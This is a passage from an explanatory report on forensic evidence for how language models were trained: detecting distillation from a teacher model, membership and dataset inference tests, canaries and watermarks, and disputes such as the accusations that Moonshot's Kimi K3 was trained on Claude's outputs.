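The third row shows how much Rawat and colleagues' test depends on its reference model. If the reference was already trained on R1's outputs, the subtraction removes that influence, and the score measures only the later training. An outsider may not know that a checkpoint was already trained on another model's outputs.

SCOUT's perfect row covers only one teacher and two parent models, so it is closer to two independent successes than to twelve. SCOUT also had to choose one of the candidates, which always included R1. It correctly didn't choose R1 for either of the two base models from before distillation, but it must have attributed each of them to some other candidate.

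The conversation results also depend on the filter in step 4. On OASST1, SCOUT got all 12 right when it dropped 10 or 15 percent of the sequences, 5 when it dropped 5 percent, and 1 when it dropped none or 25 percent. The results on math prompts did not change over this range. Jang and colleagues used 15 percent throughout and note that 10 and 15 percent also worked well in their controlled experiments. Someone with a different pool of candidates would need to check the percentage again on models with known teachers.

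Those controlled experiments did allow SCOUT to abstain. They covered 59 students in three groups, trained on math or conversation and tested right after distillation. SCOUT identified the right teacher on both prompt sets for 51 of them. When Jang and colleagues removed the true teacher, it abstained for all 59. For the 38 students in the two groups of smaller models, the likelihood test identified the right teacher for 24 and made 8 false attributions. It made 22 false attributions when its threshold came from students of other teachers.

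If the 59 trials were independent, SCOUT's false positive rate would very likely be below 5 percent and its likelihood ratio at least 17, enough to raise a 20 percent probability to 81 percent. But the 59 students shared only three teachers and eight base models, so the trials were probably not independent. Every student was also distilled from a teacher, and none was merely trained on web data containing other models' answers, so these trials don't show whether SCOUT can tell distillation from contamination.

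Jang and colleagues also followed 13 public models, which had five different teachers among them, through their published training stages. Every model moved toward its documented teacher's style during distillation, and at every later stage it was still closer to that style than it had been at the start. This makes it plausible that the signal survives ordinary further training, though the researchers knew each teacher in advance and were measuring a trend, not identifying an unknown teacher.

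### Patterns in how a model routes its work

Li, Huang and colleagues included asking models their names in their comparison of detection methods, but proposed looking inside the model instead. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which some layers contain many separate subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in a layer and uses eight for each token. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on another model's outputs inherits that model's patterns in which experts handle which subjects and which work together.

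An outsider can't see a closed model's router, and many models don't have one. The researchers therefore trained a stand-in, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights, to imitate the closed model's answers to 280 prompts, and recorded the stand-in's routing. Because experts have no fixed order, the researchers compared two models using the best match between their sets of experts.

The method's reported accuracy is 94 percent with a stand-in for the teacher only, and 100 percent with stand-ins for both teacher and student. These figures come from a comparison of methods on nine pairs of small models. The 94 percent is an average over four subject areas and corresponds to eight of the nine pairs. The style classifier's 88 percent in the same test corresponds to seven. A difference of one or two pairs is weak evidence about which method is better.

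The task was also easier than a real investigation because each pair contained exactly one student of R1, and the method only had to pick which one. It didn't have to determine whether a single model was a student, or choose between possible teachers. When both models are closed, the stand-ins are trained only on the models' text, so their routing can't contain any information about the originals that the text doesn't. In that setting, the method is another way of comparing outputs that takes more computation.

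### Candidates that learned from each other

In 2026, a pool of possible teachers will usually contain models that have learned from one another or from the same third model. Jang and colleagues tested how this affects attribution by taking seven public students of R1 and, for each one, adding the other six to the ten original candidates. SCOUT picked R1 for all seven students with the original pool but for only one with the larger pool. The part-of-speech classifier and both judges also fell to one of seven.

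Suppose that A′, a student of A, joins the pool in the worked example at a distance of 0.48 from A. The other candidates' average distance to A falls from 0.68 to about 0.61, and A's score weakens from −2.0 to about −1.3. The suspect also resembles A′, so A′ gets a similar score and A loses most of the lead that supported the verdict. This happens because calibration measures whether a resemblance is unusual, and resembling A is no longer unusual in this pool.

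The likelihood test still picked R1 for six of the seven when it was given the checkpoint from before distillation. An earlier version of the suspected model is therefore very useful to an investigator, at least when the model specializes in math.

Investigators who have only text can often narrow the source only to a family of models, such as R1 and the models that learned from it. That may be enough to show that a developer's account of its training data is incomplete. It isn't enough to show a breach of one company's terms of service, because the developer may have used a freely downloadable student and never queried the original teacher. Leaving related models out of the candidate pool would produce a more specific answer, but only because the investigator had excluded the alternatives. Jang and colleagues regard the choice of candidates as an unsolved problem. Records from outside the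 model, such as a provider's account logs, can help investigators choose which models to include, but they can't show that the list is complete.

### Covering one teacher's style with another's

A second round of distillation can hide the first. Jang and colleagues took 18 students with known teachers and trained each on 800 answers from a different teacher, in 36 combinations. SCOUT identified the new teacher in 16 of the 36 cases after 40 answers, and in all 36 after 200. In a separate experiment with 18 combinations and 1,000 new answers each, they removed the new teacher from the candidate pool after training to test whether SCOUT would then identify the original one. It ranked the original teacher first in 6 of 18 cases, the rate expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates.

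The likelihood test was not much more robust. Even with the checkpoint from before either round of training, it pointed to the new teacher in 14 of the same 18 cases by the end.

This is easy enough to be a concern, because a developer who expects an audit could finish training on a few hundred answers from a model it is allowed to use. Doing so may reduce quality if the second teacher is the weaker one. Accuracy on two math benchmarks fell by 10 to 14 percentage points in that case, but rose when the second teacher was stronger. The students were small, and their first round of training also used only about 1,000 answers. A model trained on millions of a teacher's answers might keep that teacher's style for longer, but nobody has tested this.

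No cleverer test can recover a history that has stopped affecting the outputs. Jang and colleagues give the limit as a formula. If an investigator has to decide between two equally likely training histories from outputs alone, then

accuracy ≤ (1 + *d*) / 2

where *d* is the total variation distance between the outputs that the two histories produce: 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With *d* = 0.2, nobody can be right more than 60 percent of the time, whatever method they use.

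### What an abstention means

When SCOUT abstains, no candidate teacher stands out. The suspect model may have had no teacher. It may also have had a teacher that the investigator left out of the pool, two teachers in the pool with similar styles, or a teacher whose style later training has masked. An abstention doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a developer can't fairly present it as proof that the model wasn't trained on another model's outputs.

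How much an abstention by SCOUT should lower a suspicion of distillation depends on whether the model was trained further after the alleged distillation. In the controlled experiments, SCOUT failed to name the right teacher for 8 of 59 students and abstained for all 59 when the teacher was absent. If all eight failures were abstentions, an abstention has a likelihood ratio of about 0.14 and lowers a probability of 20 percent to about 3 percent. This estimate applies to a model that has had no training since distillation. If the developer then trained it on another teacher's answers until the original teacher ranked no higher than chance, the ratio is close to 1 and the probability stays near 20 percent. Usually only the developer knows whether this further training took place.

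## Testing whether a dataset was used in training

Distillation can change how a model writes, and an investigator can look for that change. A newspaper that suspects a developer of training on its archive usually can't rely on a change in style, because the archive is a tiny part of the trillions of tokens in a pre-training set. It has to look for a fainter trace in the model's predictions, since training tends to make a model slightly better at predicting the training text than similar text it wasn't trained on.

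Membership inference uses this difference to test whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied it as a privacy problem in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where even the fact that a patient is included is sensitive. Researchers still call these tests "attacks" because of this concern with privacy.

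### Why a single text leaves so little trace

The simplest test classifies a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below some threshold, meaning that the model predicts the text well. But loss is also low on simple, predictable text that the model was never trained on. Better tests therefore account for the text's difficulty. They may compare the loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, with the loss after some words are swapped for synonyms, or with another model's loss on the same text. One well-known variant, Min-K%, uses only the words to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities.

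Researchers usually score these tests by AUC, the chance that a test rates a random training text as more likely to be in the training set than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) found that Min-K% scored close to 0.5 on Wikipedia articles from the Pile, where the training and non-training articles came from the same source and period.

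A text often leaves only a weak trace in a model because developers often train on each text only once, and later training adjusts the same weights. Near-copies make the trace even harder to identify. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training set may overlap heavily with one inside it. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these attacks often misidentify such texts as part of the training set, and that an accused company can use this to discredit the auditor.

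A better attack might still find more. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, each on a random half of a pool of web pages. For any page, they could then compare the target model's loss with the losses of models trained on the page and models trained without it. Each attack used 128 of these reference models.

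When the researchers trained the target model once on a typical amount of text for its size, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest, with no steady trend in between. Repeating the data helped much more than making the model larger. A model with 44 million weights gave an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its data, and 0.744 after two passes through half as much data.

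The pool contained about 14 million pages, half of which were in the training set. Of the 1,000 pages that the attack rated most likely to be in the training set, 713 were. A place in that top 1,000 therefore has a likelihood ratio of 713/287, or about 2.5. Even this would raise a 20 percent probability that a page was in the training set to only 38 percent. The attack's classification of a single page could also change when the researchers changed the order of the training data.

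An outsider can't run this attack on a commercial model, because it requires the developer's training recipe and similar data. The models tested were also small, so the exact figures may not carry over to current ones. Still, the results make it hard to believe that a less demanding test could reliably show that a particular article was in a model's training data.

Hayes and colleagues also tried to get the model to reproduce the 713 pages it had trained on. They estimate that even the easiest page would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. Training on a text can therefore leave a detectable trace in a model that will almost never reproduce the text.

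### Adding up many weak signals

Dataset inference asks about a whole collection instead of one text. The method of Maini and colleagues needs two sets from the same source: a suspect set that the owner published and a held-out set that the owner never released. A novelist might supply published chapters and unpublished drafts. An arbiter with access to the model's token probabilities then takes four steps:

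1. Compute many membership scores for every text. Maini and colleagues used 52, many of them overlapping.
2. Divide each set in two. On the first halves, fit a linear model that weights the scores so as to separate suspect texts from held-out ones.
3. Apply those weights to the second halves, which gives each text one combined score.
4. Run a t-test, a standard check of whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, and report the p-value.

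The arbiter has to learn the weights because no single score works for every kind of text. The score based on swapping in synonyms, for example, worked well on philosophy papers but did worse than guessing on medical abstracts. Step 3 uses fresh texts so that coincidences in the texts used to fit the linear model don't inflate its results.

A small example, with invented numbers and only one score, shows why volume helps. Suppose a model's loss averages 2.48 on the suspect texts and 2.50 on the held-out ones, and varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.20. A test of single texts would have an AUC of about 0.53, which is nearly useless. But with *n* texts in each set, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is only

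0.20 × √(2/*n*)

| Texts in each set | Standard error | Difference of 0.02, in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 2.2 | 0.013 |
| 5,000 | 0.004 | 5.0 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models and 20 parts of the Pile. With 1,000 texts, the p-value was below their threshold of 0.1 for every part the model had trained on, and often below 10⁻³⁰. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. When they compared two sets the model had never seen, the p-value was always above 0.1.

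### When the held-out text is different

The calculation in the table is the same whatever caused the losses to differ. If the published chapters are slightly easier to predict because an editor polished them, 5,000 passages would give a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁷ even for a model trained on neither version. Adding more passages would make this misleading p-value even smaller.

Many published successes of membership inference seem to have this flaw. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tests methods that try to tell training texts from other texts without querying any model. These methods beat the best reported attack on all eight datasets tested, each of which researchers had used to evaluate attacks. One of the datasets, WikiMIA, takes its training texts from Wikipedia pages written before 2017 and its other texts from pages written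 after the start of 2023. On WikiMIA, at a 5 percent false positive rate, the best reported attack identified 43.2 percent of the training texts, while a classifier that only counted words identified 94.7 percent.

Narrowing the gap in dates reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For scientific papers from February and March 2023, Das and colleagues still did slightly better than the best attack. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a tag used for a conference with a March deadline.

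Maini and colleagues showed how this leads to a false accusation. They used Wikipedia articles that Pythia had not trained on as the suspect texts and compared them with articles written after 2023. Min-K% reached an AUC of about 0.7, although neither group was in the training data.

Even one author's work can be too varied for dataset inference. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts by a single blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a Pythia model on 450. They then tested posts the model had not seen, using other unseen posts as the held-out set. The test gave a false positive in all five runs, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Each post has its own subject and vocabulary, and the differences grew when the researchers took more passages per post. Passages from one post aren't independent samples, so a t-test that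 counts each passage separately overstates the evidence.

Dataset inference can fail even on benchmarks, the public question sets that developers use to test models, although their existing split into training and test questions seems to suit the method. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) compared the training and test questions of three benchmarks on three sizes of OLMo 2. Dataset inference reported training every time, but OLMo 2 had trained on only one of the three benchmarks. A positive result in that comparison was as common for benchmarks the model had not trained on as for the one it had, so its likelihood ratio was 1.

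An investigator can look for such differences without querying the suspect model, by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier succeeds, the held-out set is unsuitable. Passing this check isn't enough, though, because in one of the blog runs the classifier scored an AUC of only 0.52 and dataset inference still gave a p-value of 0.002. Running the whole test on a model that predates the texts would also help. If the test is also positive for that model, the sets differ for some reason other than training.

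### Manufacturing the held-out text

Most owners never set aside any text for comparison, so Zhao and colleagues generated some. Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the suspect texts failed, because it used words like "remarkable" and "moreover" so often that a classifier could identify its paraphrases with an AUC of 0.99. They succeeded by cutting the texts into short pieces, training a generator on some of them, and having it write new endings for the rest. The real endings served as the suspect set and the generated ones as the held-out set.

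The real and generated endings still differ slightly, so Zhao and colleagues train two classifiers to tell them apart. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the suspect model trained on the real endings, those scores should help the second classifier outperform the first, which the researchers check with a t-test.

On the blog posts, this gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts in the training data and 0.13 for the others. It was also right for all 16 parts of the Pile that Zhao and colleagues tried, at a threshold of 0.05. But for four of the 16 sets that the model had not trained on, the p-value was between 0.06 and 0.09, so they would have been false positives at the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used.

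Zarzecki and colleagues later tested both approaches on four parts of the Pile and four sizes of Pythia, at a threshold of 0.1.

| Held-out text | Training sets detected, of 16 | Other sets wrongly flagged, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Real text from the same source | 12 | 0 |
| Generated, from 2,000 texts | 0 | 4 |
| Generated, from nearly all the text available | 7 | 0 |

With only 2,000 texts, the generator produced endings that were easy to recognize, and the results were misleading. With far more text, the method produced no false positives but missed more than half of the real cases. It may therefore suit a large publisher better than a single author.

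Other repairs are for APIs that don't return token probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the dataset and measures how much its answers change on the rest. The change is larger if the model has already trained on that data. This test needs a host that allows fine-tuning and a baseline for how much answers normally change. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also works without probabilities, but not if the developer used less than half of the dataset.

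### The argument that these tests cannot prove training

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that no improvement of this kind can turn membership inference into proof. The relevant false positive rate is the chance that the test would give a positive result for this model if its developer had left the text out of training. Measuring that rate would mean repeatedly training the same model without the text. Outsiders don't know how the model was trained or what else was in the data, and even one such training run would be extremely expensive.

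Owners therefore estimate the rate from other texts, but according to the paper, each kind has a problem. Later texts differ from the dataset in date and topic. Texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff are more alike, but they cover only a few weeks, and the developer may have copied the website a year before the cutoff. Unpublished drafts are usually less polished than the final version.

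Drafts are also flawed as held-out texts because publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on none of the novels would still predict the Potter version better than the Osborne version, because its training data would include reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about Harry Potter. Generated endings have the same problem, since those pages can also make the real endings easier to predict.

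This objection is strong for a bestseller or a major newspaper, which thousands of other pages quote, but weak for a blog that nobody quoted.

The broader argument convincingly shows that a positive result isn't proof, but it is a less convincing reason to ignore the result. Researchers now have better ways to measure error rates on models with known training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, compare texts that a model saw before a certain point in training with texts from the same shuffled data that were scheduled for later. *Hubble* (2025) provides models whose developers randomly inserted chosen texts into the training data at different frequencies. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) compares 15 attacks on matched and deliberately mismatched data.

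Zhang, Das and colleagues reply that an error rate measured on one set of models offers no insight into a commercial model. That seems too strict, because investigators of secret models nearly always have to use error rates measured on other models. But such a rate is an estimate, and it can be wrong by any amount if the suspect texts and held-out texts are poorly matched.

### Canaries

The comparison of two models' weights had an exact false positive rate because it relied on random choices that a developer had made. An owner can get the same guarantee by making a random choice before publishing. The method that Zhang, Das and colleagues endorse uses a canary, a meaningless string that the owner plants in the text:

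1. Define a large set of *N* possible strings, such as all nine-digit numbers, and draw one at random.
2. Publish it with the article, for example in a part of the web page's code that readers don't see.
3. Later, measure the suspect model's loss on every string in the set, or on a random sample, and rank them.
4. Report training only if the published string is among the *k* with the lowest loss.

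Then

false positive rate ≤ *k*/*N*

If the model was never exposed to the string, the owner's draw was independent of the model. The drawn string was therefore equally likely to land anywhere in the model's ranking, and only *k* of the *N* places count as a positive. With 1,000 strings and *k* = 10, the false positive rate is at most 1 percent, whatever else the developer trained on, and nobody has to retrain a model to establish that.

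The string has to be meaningless so that nobody writes about it, which avoids the Harry Potter problem. As with verbatim reproduction, a positive result doesn't show whether the developer used the owner's page or a copy of it.

Even a test with a low false positive rate can miss a canary, because a large model may barely learn a string that appears only once in its training data. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted random sequences in books used to train a model with 1.3 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens. Sequences repeated 100 times in a book were undetectable. Sequences of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75, but that many repetitions add 100,000 tokens, roughly doubling the length of the average book in the collection (98,000 tokens). Few novelists would accept that, though a website can hide the added text more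 easily.

Owners of many documents can combine weaker signals by planting a different sequence in each. The sequences they generated but didn't publish are then a held-out set from exactly the same distribution, so the t-test is justified. If the scores follow a bell curve and the AUC is 0.75, comparing 20 published sequences with 20 unpublished ones gives a typical p-value of about 0.001.

A watermark spreads the random choice throughout the text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the owner has a language model rewrite the text with a slight preference for words from one of them. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the preference. Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept this design, and cite detection when as little as 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. One owner's work could plausibly make up that much of a fine-tuning set, but almost never that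 much of a pre-training set.

*STAMP Your Content* (2025) has a dataset's owner make several watermarked rewrites of it, publish one and keep the others for comparison. Watermarked rewrites gave p-values at least 100 times smaller than ordinary rewrites did. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) bounds the false positive rate without needing token probabilities, and its tests on four models cover fine-tuning.

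### Verbatim reconstruction

For text that is already public, the remaining method that Zhang, Das and colleagues accept is to get the model to reproduce a long passage. They give a rough bound:

false positive rate ≲ prompts tried / plausible continuations

If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", that is no evidence that it was trained on a particular dataset, because no other continuation is likely. The first half-sentence of a news report could continue in a great many ways, so the bound on the probability that a model would reproduce the rest without having trained on the report is very small.

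The bound assumes that all plausible continuations are about equally likely, which isn't true of licenses and other formulaic text. It also depends on the number of prompts, so an owner should disclose every prompt they tried. Prompts should be short, because a long one can reveal much of the answer.

### Deduplication and paraphrasing

Developers routinely remove duplicates from their training data to save computation, which also removes much of the signal these tests rely on. With 500 texts, dataset inference gave weaker results for Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile. Deduplication especially threatens canaries that depend on a thousand exact repetitions. *Mosaic Memory* (2024) avoids this problem by varying each copy slightly. When the researchers replaced four tokens in each copy, the AUC fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, and they could place the changes so that deduplication was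 very unlikely to catch the copies. They planted these sequences during fine-tuning, where models remember more than in pre-training.

Paraphrasing the training text weakens membership tests more. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) consider an accused developer who rewrites the text before training on it. They had other models paraphrase the prose while keeping headings, citations and code, and chose versions that shared as few words as possible with the original but kept its meaning. They then fine-tuned a Llama model on the result for three passes, which should make detection easier. Nine membership attacks became much weaker even though the model had learned what the texts said. Some signal remained in certain settings.

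A canary that carries meaning may survive paraphrasing better than a random string. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.86 after full paraphrasing, because some of its canaries steer the text toward particular topics, which survive rewriting. But other people can also write about those topics, so these canaries carry a higher risk of false positives than random strings do.

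A negative result is weak evidence even when no one has tried to evade the test. Zarzecki and colleagues ran dataset inference on seven medical models using MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and it did not detect the training questions in any of them.

### What an owner has to do before publishing

A valid test depends mostly on decisions that the owner makes before the text goes online:

- Draw the canaries at random, with a different one for each document, and vary the copies if they repeat.
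- Deposit the full set of possible strings, the draw and the date with someone independent. Otherwise the developer can say that the owner picked the string after seeing how the model ranked it.
- For dataset inference, choose at random which finished documents to hold back, instead of relying on rejected drafts. Hold back many whole documents, and treat each document as one observation.
- Keep the unpublished strings and documents off the web and out of chatbots until the test, since a developer could train on those too.
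- Fix the test, the threshold and the number of queries in advance.

Most of these tests also require the model's token probabilities, which the owner may have to ask a court or regulator to obtain. The owner of an archive that has been online for years can't do any of this retroactively. They can plant canaries in new articles, but a positive result would be evidence only about those articles.

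## How the evidence held up in real disputes

The parties to real disputes have rarely planted canaries or trained control models in advance. They rely instead on statements a model happened to produce, a provider's server logs, and measurements of published weights.

### Kimi K3 and Claude

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 15 July 2026. On 17 July the model called itself Claude in 4 of 10 answers, but by 20 July it had stopped doing so.

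Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested K3 at about the same time. Most of its claims to be Claude came in response to a single phrasing of the question. Greenblatt's reference models, a Qwen and a GPT, made no such claim in 48 answers each, which puts their true rates below about 6 percent. But the Qwen may have been a poor reference, because Anthropic later accused Alibaba of using Claude's outputs to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If Anthropic is right and Greenblatt's Qwen was one of those versions, then a model trained on Claude's outputs gave 48 answers without claiming to be Claude.

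Greenblatt also wrote the opening of K3's answer and let the model continue. K3 then produced dated identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which real Claude models never give for themselves. K3 could have learned these from public software, because programmers write them in code that calls Claude, or from raw API records, because the API returns one with each answer. The identifiers are evidence against only one source, a collection of Claude's answers without the API data, which wouldn't contain them.

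Another of Greenblatt's findings weakens the argument that K3 calling itself Claude is evidence that it was trained on Claude's outputs. When K3's hidden reasoning mentioned a company it should not claim as its maker, that company was OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic. Moonshot may have trained K3 specifically not to call itself ChatGPT. If so, that training ruled out the most common wrong name, and K3 could have given Claude as the next most likely one without any special influence from Claude's outputs.

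The answers of 17 July came from the experiment that gave seven models one another's names. It mainly tested whether a model had learned more of Claude than the name, by measuring what else changed when the model was told it was Claude. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave uncensored answers to 17 percent of questions on sensitive Chinese topics by default and to 85 percent when told it was Claude. But telling it that its developer was based in the West raised the figure to between 62 and 81 percent, so most of the change had little to do with Claude in particular.

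K3 accepted the name Claude in only 5 of 10 answers, and its behavior hardly changed. (The political questions were no use here, because Moonshot's API blocked most of them before they reached the model.) The researchers also counted how many of each model's answers showed certain verbal habits:

| Model | A preface like "I want to be direct with you" | "genuinely" | "I appreciate" | A long dash |
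|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 92% | 1% | 0% |
| K3 | 11% | 56% | 21% | 95% |
| K3 told it is Claude | 11% | 48% | 23% | 92% |
| GLM | 12% | 28% | 11% | 54% |
| GLM told it is Claude | 42% | 69% | 61% | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 37% | 0% | 92% |

K3 used Claude's most distinctive preface about an eighth as often as Sonnet did. This is decent evidence that K3's usual style isn't just Claude's, but weaker evidence against distillation. The researchers chose the phrases by hand and compared K3 with Sonnet, whereas Anthropic says Moonshot mostly forwarded requests to Opus, a larger Claude model. Training on Claude's code and tool use also wouldn't necessarily pass on its conversational phrases.

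GLM identified itself correctly in all ten answers, yet it could imitate Claude far more readily than K3 could, which makes it a difficult case for anyone who treats the name a model gives as evidence of its origins. GLM wrote "I appreciate" in 61 percent of answers, compared with 1 percent for Sonnet, so it seems to have learned a stereotype of Claude.

### What Anthropic's account records add

The strongest evidence against Moonshot came from Anthropic's own logs. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges and roughly 24,000 accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on internet addresses, infrastructure and request metadata. Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI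 labs of Claude distillation*.

If the attribution is right, the logs show who collected the answers, which a self-report can't do. The volume of answers was also more than enough to change a model's name, since the transfer experiment did that with a thousand. However, outsiders have to trust Anthropic's reading of its own logs, and Anthropic is a competitor that also cites these campaigns in arguing for export controls.

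In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed another 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. It alleged that Moonshot had extracted Claude's reasoning from saved exchanges to train its models. It also alleged that Moonshot had silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presented the answers as Kimi's.

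A question forwarded to Claude could have produced a true answer of "I am Claude". In that case, the change between 17 and 20 July could mean that Moonshot stopped forwarding such questions, rather than that it corrected K3. Nobody has shown that the ten answers came from forwarded questions. Forwarding also can't explain the dated identifiers, since real Claude models don't give them, and K3's verbal habits were mostly unlike Sonnet's. Token counts for the ten calls might have helped to settle whether they were forwarded, as they did for the Llama 4 Maverick endpoint. Running a model's published weights on a separate machine would rule out forwarding.

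Account records can occasionally show training as well as the collection of answers. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs, so evidence of the training would have passed through Anthropic's servers. Anthropic has not published similar detail about how it knows what Moonshot did with the answers.

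The same records can also miss a student or point to the wrong one. SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude, so a company that only bought transcripts would not appear in the records as a customer. Some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

### Claude at some time, or Fable in particular

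On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model. This is a much narrower claim than that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs at some time. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

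The next day Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Xian's sarcastic post: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Other critics called the accusation political and argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The copyright argument concerns whether distillation is theft and doesn't help settle whether it happened.

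Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Fable contributed to most of K3's training, because two weeks is too short to pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion weights. The dates don't exclude a short final round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers, since two weeks is enough time to collect some answers and train on them. The transfer experiment took about 16 updates, and Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

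Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, concluding that K3's developers had clearly distilled Claude and "likely largely from Fable". One argument discussed there relies on a report that K3 was oddly weak at cybersecurity. Fable refuses many cybersecurity tasks, so a model trained on its answers would see few examples of them. But a developer might neglect cybersecurity for other reasons. Mowshowitz also notes that K3's preliminary score on a broad index of capabilities was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so its overall performance can be explained without a sudden contribution from Fable.

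K3's statements about itself don't help determine whether it was trained on outputs from Fable or from an older Claude. China-US Focus described Kimi calling itself Claude in early March, months before Fable was public. K3 could easily have kept that habit without training on Fable's outputs, so its statements are about as likely under either explanation. The identifier that Greenblatt published belongs to an older model, Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

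Anthropic's September account counts against the White House version. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted up to August and reports only one distillation case involving Fable or the related Mythos models, an attempt on Fable by Zhipu. The Moonshot requests it describes went overwhelmingly to Opus. Anthropic had good reason to mention Fable if it had found Moonshot distilling it, although it couldn't tell from its logs whether Moonshot had bought transcripts from someone else.

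The dispute ended without an agreed finding. The claim about Fable still has no published evidence. The broader claim is much better supported, mostly by Anthropic's records, and Xian's reply about the fifteen days doesn't address it.

### Claude's Chinese names

Claude makes the reverse mistake when it calls itself DeepSeek or Qwen in Chinese. A reseller substituting a cheaper model can't explain these answers, because the August sweep also got wrong names from Anthropic's own API.

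There is little other evidence that Anthropic trained Claude on DeepSeek's or Qwen's outputs. No provider has published account records against Anthropic like those against Moonshot. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* mentions that people often blame both kinds of confusion on careless distillation, but only the accusations against Chinese companies have become a diplomatic issue.

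Some of this difference in treatment is justified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is three times as likely to give a wrong name if it was deliberately distilled than if it wasn't. Someone who thinks, because of the account records, that there is an 80 percent chance Moonshot did this should raise that to 92 percent after seeing a wrong name. Someone who thinks there is a 2 percent chance Anthropic did should raise that to about 6 percent. The same statement leads to opposite conclusions because the other evidence is so different.

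The likelihood ratios may differ too. If web text alone caused the mistakes, we would expect Kimi to call itself ChatGPT in English. But web text could easily lead Claude to call itself DeepSeek in Chinese, so Claude's mistake is less surprising. The web-text explanation would be stronger if GPT and Gemini models also name Chinese assistants when they err in Chinese. It would be weaker if only Claude does so, or if Claude starts naming DeepSeek in English. If Moonshot trained K3 not to say "ChatGPT", the contrast between the two cases is smaller than it looks.

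It is not justified to treat Kimi's sentence as an admission and Claude's as an error. More than a third of the models in *Some models don't identify with their official name* claimed to be another model at least once, so such a claim is weak evidence on its own. The weaker claim, that the training data included some text written by the named model, is plausible in both cases. In Claude's case, Chinese users have posted many of DeepSeek's answers online, and Anthropic trains on web text.

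Nobody has resolved the matter, and there has been little pressure to.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026, Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. In its announcement, the company credited the model's gains to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining starts from an existing model, so the phrase implied that Composer 2 was built on one. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* points out that the company didn't name that model. The charts comparing Composer 2 with its rivals also omitted Kimi K2.5, but this is weak evidence because companies leave rivals out of charts for many reasons.

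Evidence other than Composer 2's statements about itself decided the case. A developer examining the traffic between Cursor's software and its servers found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Engineers had given the model this label for their own use. It named a base model, and "rl" fitted the reinforcement learning that Cursor had described.

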